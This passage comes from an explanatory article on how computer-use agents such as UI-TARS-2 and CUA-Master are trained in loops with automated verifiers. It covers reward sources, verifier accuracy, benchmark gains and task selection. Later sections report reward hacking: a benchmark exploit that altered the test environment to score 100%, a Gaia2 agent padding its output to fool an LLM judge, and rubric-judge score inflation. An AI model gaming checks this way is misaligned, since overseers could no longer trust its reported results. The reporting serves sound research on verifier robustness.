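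When an annotator takes part, the model proposes each action and the annotator accepts it or replaces it with a better one. The annotator therefore corrects the model's mistakes as they happen, whereas ordinary human demonstrations rarely show how to recover from them. ByteDance calls the data strictly on-policy, although each correction can lead to a screen the model would not have reached alone.

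ByteDance says that no data goes to waste because even bad attempts have a use. There is a reason to be wary of this. With $a(x,y)=1$ for attempts that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the calculation used earlier for Llama 3's code gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(1-a(x,y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[a(x,y)\big]$$

A policy that imitates its own failures therefore tends to fail more often. A weaker checkpoint can still learn from a stronger model's failed attempt if, say, 19 of its 20 steps were correct, and the later training stages may undo some of the harm. ByteDance doesn't report a comparison with a loop that discards failures, so we can't tell whether reusing them helps.

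### Where the reward comes from

The reward in reinforcement learning depends on the type of task:

| Task type | What decides whether an attempt succeeded |
|---|---|
| Small browser games | A script that reads the score, level or remaining lives |
| Finding information on the web | A language model that compares the answer with a reference answer |
| General tasks on 690 websites | UI-TARS-2 itself, from the text of the attempt and the last five screenshots |

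The website tasks have no reference answer, so ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 to verify the results. This brings back the risk that the verifier and the policy share blind spots.

ByteDance tested this verifier on 300 attempts that people had labelled, and it achieved an F1 score of 83.8%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of approved attempts that really succeeded, with recall $R$, the share of successes that the verifier approved:

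$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, a precision of 75% and a recall of 95% would give this score, and a quarter of the approved attempts would be failures. ByteDance doesn't publish the precision or recall, but describes the false positive rate as "relatively high".

The company nevertheless found the verifier good enough for training. It argues that a failed attempt often contains many correct steps, and that the benefit of rewarding these outweighs the harm of rewarding the wrong ones. This is plausible if the verifier's errors are scattered. But if the verifier regularly approves attempts that stop before saving the file, the policy will learn to stop early. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on a similar agent from Alibaba, lists premature completion as one of six recurring errors.

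Screenshots can also miss part of the computer's state, so a verifier has to interact with the computer to gather more evidence (*VeriCUA*, 2026). Even the visible evidence is hard to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found false positive rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier model judges. Their own verifier picks the most relevant screenshots for each success criterion instead of looking only at the last few. It reduced the rate to between 1% and 8%, and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

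### Results by model generation

ByteDance reports benchmark results for each generation of the model, and for the final round before and after reinforcement learning, but not for every round:

| Model | OSWorld (desktop) | AndroidWorld (phone) | Online-Mind2Web (browser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 24.6% | 44.6% | Not reported |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 64.2% | 75.8% |
| UI-TARS-2, final round, before reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 64.6% | 83.7% |
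| UI-TARS-2, finished model | 47.5% | 73.3% | 88.2% |

On the desktop and phone tests, nearly all the improvement over UI-TARS-1.5 came from the final stage of reinforcement learning, though most of that stage's interface tasks took place in a browser. The generations also differ in data and methods, so the table can't show how much repeating the loop contributed.

OSWorld's scripts check the outcome of each task, so the rise from 43.0% to 47.5% is better evidence of real progress than the verifier's scores. ByteDance's staff also inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs that the policy was exploiting them.

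In the 15 games, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 44% to 60% of a human player's. Scores fell in three of them, so an exact reward doesn't guarantee improvement on every task.

### CUA-Master's rounds

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUA-Master* that an agent learning only from its own experience will eventually stop improving. Their loop adds knowledge from tutorial videos on YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili.

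A separate model, the annotator, finds tasks in the videos and infers the presenter's actions. It breaks these demonstrations into reusable operations and combines these into new tasks, each with its own verifier. The researchers control the difficulty by choosing how many operations and applications a task involves.

An agent then attempts the tasks on virtual machines. If an attempt fails, the annotator looks for the step where it first went wrong. The system restores the machine to a snapshot from before that step, and the agent tries again, given a description of the failure but not the solution. On tasks with 40 operations in three applications, the success rate was 49.8% with this method, compared with 14.6% when each failed attempt was restarted from the beginning.

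The researchers ran three rounds of supervised training, which added about 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. After each round, they analysed the model's failures to decide what data to collect next. They restarted from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model each time and trained it on all the data collected so far, much as Wolf and colleagues recommended for preference loops. They then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks, with rewards from the verifiers.

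| Benchmark | Starting model | CUA-Master |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 |

Scores rose by more than 25 points on OSWorld Verified and WeaveBench over the rounds. On the two harder benchmarks, the final stage of reinforcement learning added about 15 points each, which was roughly two-fifths of the total gain on OSWorld 2.0 and three-fifths on Agents' Last Exam.

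Yu and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning because the gains from supervised training were levelling off. The third round also added the fewest tasks, so a larger one might have produced a bigger gain. A newer general-purpose Qwen model of the same size scored about as well on both OSWorld tests (81.2 and 36.5), but only 14.1 on WeaveBench, which combines mouse and keyboard control with typed commands.

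### When a model labels data for its successor

Yu and colleagues also compared annotators. In one version of the loop, the model from each round annotated the data for the next, which brought "relatively limited" gains. Stronger annotators consistently brought larger gains.

This result is informative because the self-annotating loop had outside information from the videos and ran its tasks on real software, so the theoretical limit on what a closed loop can learn doesn't apply. But the agent could benefit from the videos only as far as its own model could interpret them.

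The annotator also writes the verifiers. If it hasn't learned that a spreadsheet's totals must be recalculated before export, it may overlook that step in a video and leave it out of both the task and the check. The program that runs the check will then approve a file with the wrong totals. Using a program prevents the policy from influencing the verdict while the check runs, but if the policy wrote the check, the check can still omit steps the policy doesn't recognize as necessary.

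The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the verifiers. The annotator has eight roles, including choosing videos, labelling actions, designing tasks and diagnosing failures, and all of them changed together. A stronger annotator also passes on its knowledge through the actions it labels, so part of the larger gain probably comes from learning from a better model rather than from the loop. To separate these effects, researchers could let a strong model write only the verifiers while the policy did everything else.

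Dependence on a stronger model also limits how much the loop can improve a model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator's ability limits the quality of their data. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which trains small models to use tools, keeps a new task only if a strong model can solve it. This removes impossible tasks, but also any that the strong model can't yet do.

### Incomplete checks and cheating

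A verifier can reject valid solutions. According to *Veritas* (2026), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and found that 61.1% had tests that could reject a valid solution. A policy trained on such tests would learn to avoid some valid solutions.

Approving bad work is usually more dangerous than rejecting good work, because reinforcement learning will make the approved behaviour more common. *Veritas* describes an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. It worked because the official checker ran its tests in an environment the agent could alter, then accepted the results.

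A policy can also discover such weaknesses during training. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, the verifier used a language model for some of its checks. The agent learned to add increasingly complex code to its output, which led the language model to approve failed attempts. Adding a check on style fixed this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained policies from three starting points, all of which already produced some answers that exploited the verifier. In one case, correctness fell throughout training while the approval rate rose. In another, correctness began to fall later, and in the third both measures kept rising.

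False approvals matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a verifier approves every success and 5% of failures. If a policy succeeds on 80% of attempts, only about 1% of the approved attempts are failures, but if it succeeds on 5%, almost half are. A loop that moves on to harder tasks therefore needs more accurate verifiers, even if the old ones worked well on easier ones.

Developers can improve verifiers in rounds too. *OpenComputer* (2026) uses real agent runs to find and repair errors in its verifiers. Alibaba tests each verifier on attempts by several models, then has a model judge whether the verifier's verdicts match the evidence. This produced about 10,000 tasks with validated verifiers, which Alibaba reserves for reinforcement learning.

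For supervised training, Alibaba uses a cheaper model judge to select useful steps from both successful and failed attempts. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* finds that training on these steps works at least as well as training on whole attempts that passed a program's check. This method is also more selective than ByteDance's, which adds whole failed attempts to the pre-training data.

### Finding tasks of the right difficulty

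CUA-Master and Alibaba's agent both use versions of GRPO, so they learn nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With a success rate $p$ and eight independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for a task the policy solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. As the policy improves, its old tasks stop being useful, much as near-ties become more common when annotators rank two good answers.

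Alibaba concentrates training on tasks that the policy sometimes solves. It occasionally tries the other tasks and returns them to regular training when a hard one becomes solvable or performance on an old one declines. *SCALECUA* (2026) also directs attempts towards tasks at the limit of the model's ability, and CUA-Master adapts its reinforcement learning method. *AgenticQwen* uses each round's tasks as starting points for harder ones.

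These methods still need tasks with verifiers, which most everyday tasks lack. Training may therefore cover mainly tasks that are easy to check, so benchmark scores may be weak evidence of how well an agent does other tasks.

### What the final state doesn't show

An agent can reach the right result and still do something the user didn't want. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys the requested product but adds a warranty. This attempt would pass a check for the product alone. No one can list every such mistake in advance, so their verifier makes a separate pass through each attempt to look for unrequested side effects.

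Users may also disagree about what counts as success. If someone asks for a restaurant booking through one website and the agent books through another, some users will be satisfied and others won't. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users care mainly about getting the table, but the booking record can't show whether this assumption about preferences is right.

Tone is also hard to check. A program can confirm that an email went to the right person with the right attachment, but not that it was tactful. Developers can have a model score such qualities against a rubric, but the policy can then exploit the scoring model's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, while those from a panel of reference judges rose much less and then levelled off.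 In an earlier test, GPT-4o mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 76% to 82% of judgements. A stronger judge agreed on 92% but cost substantially more to run, which is partly why developers still use weaker ones.
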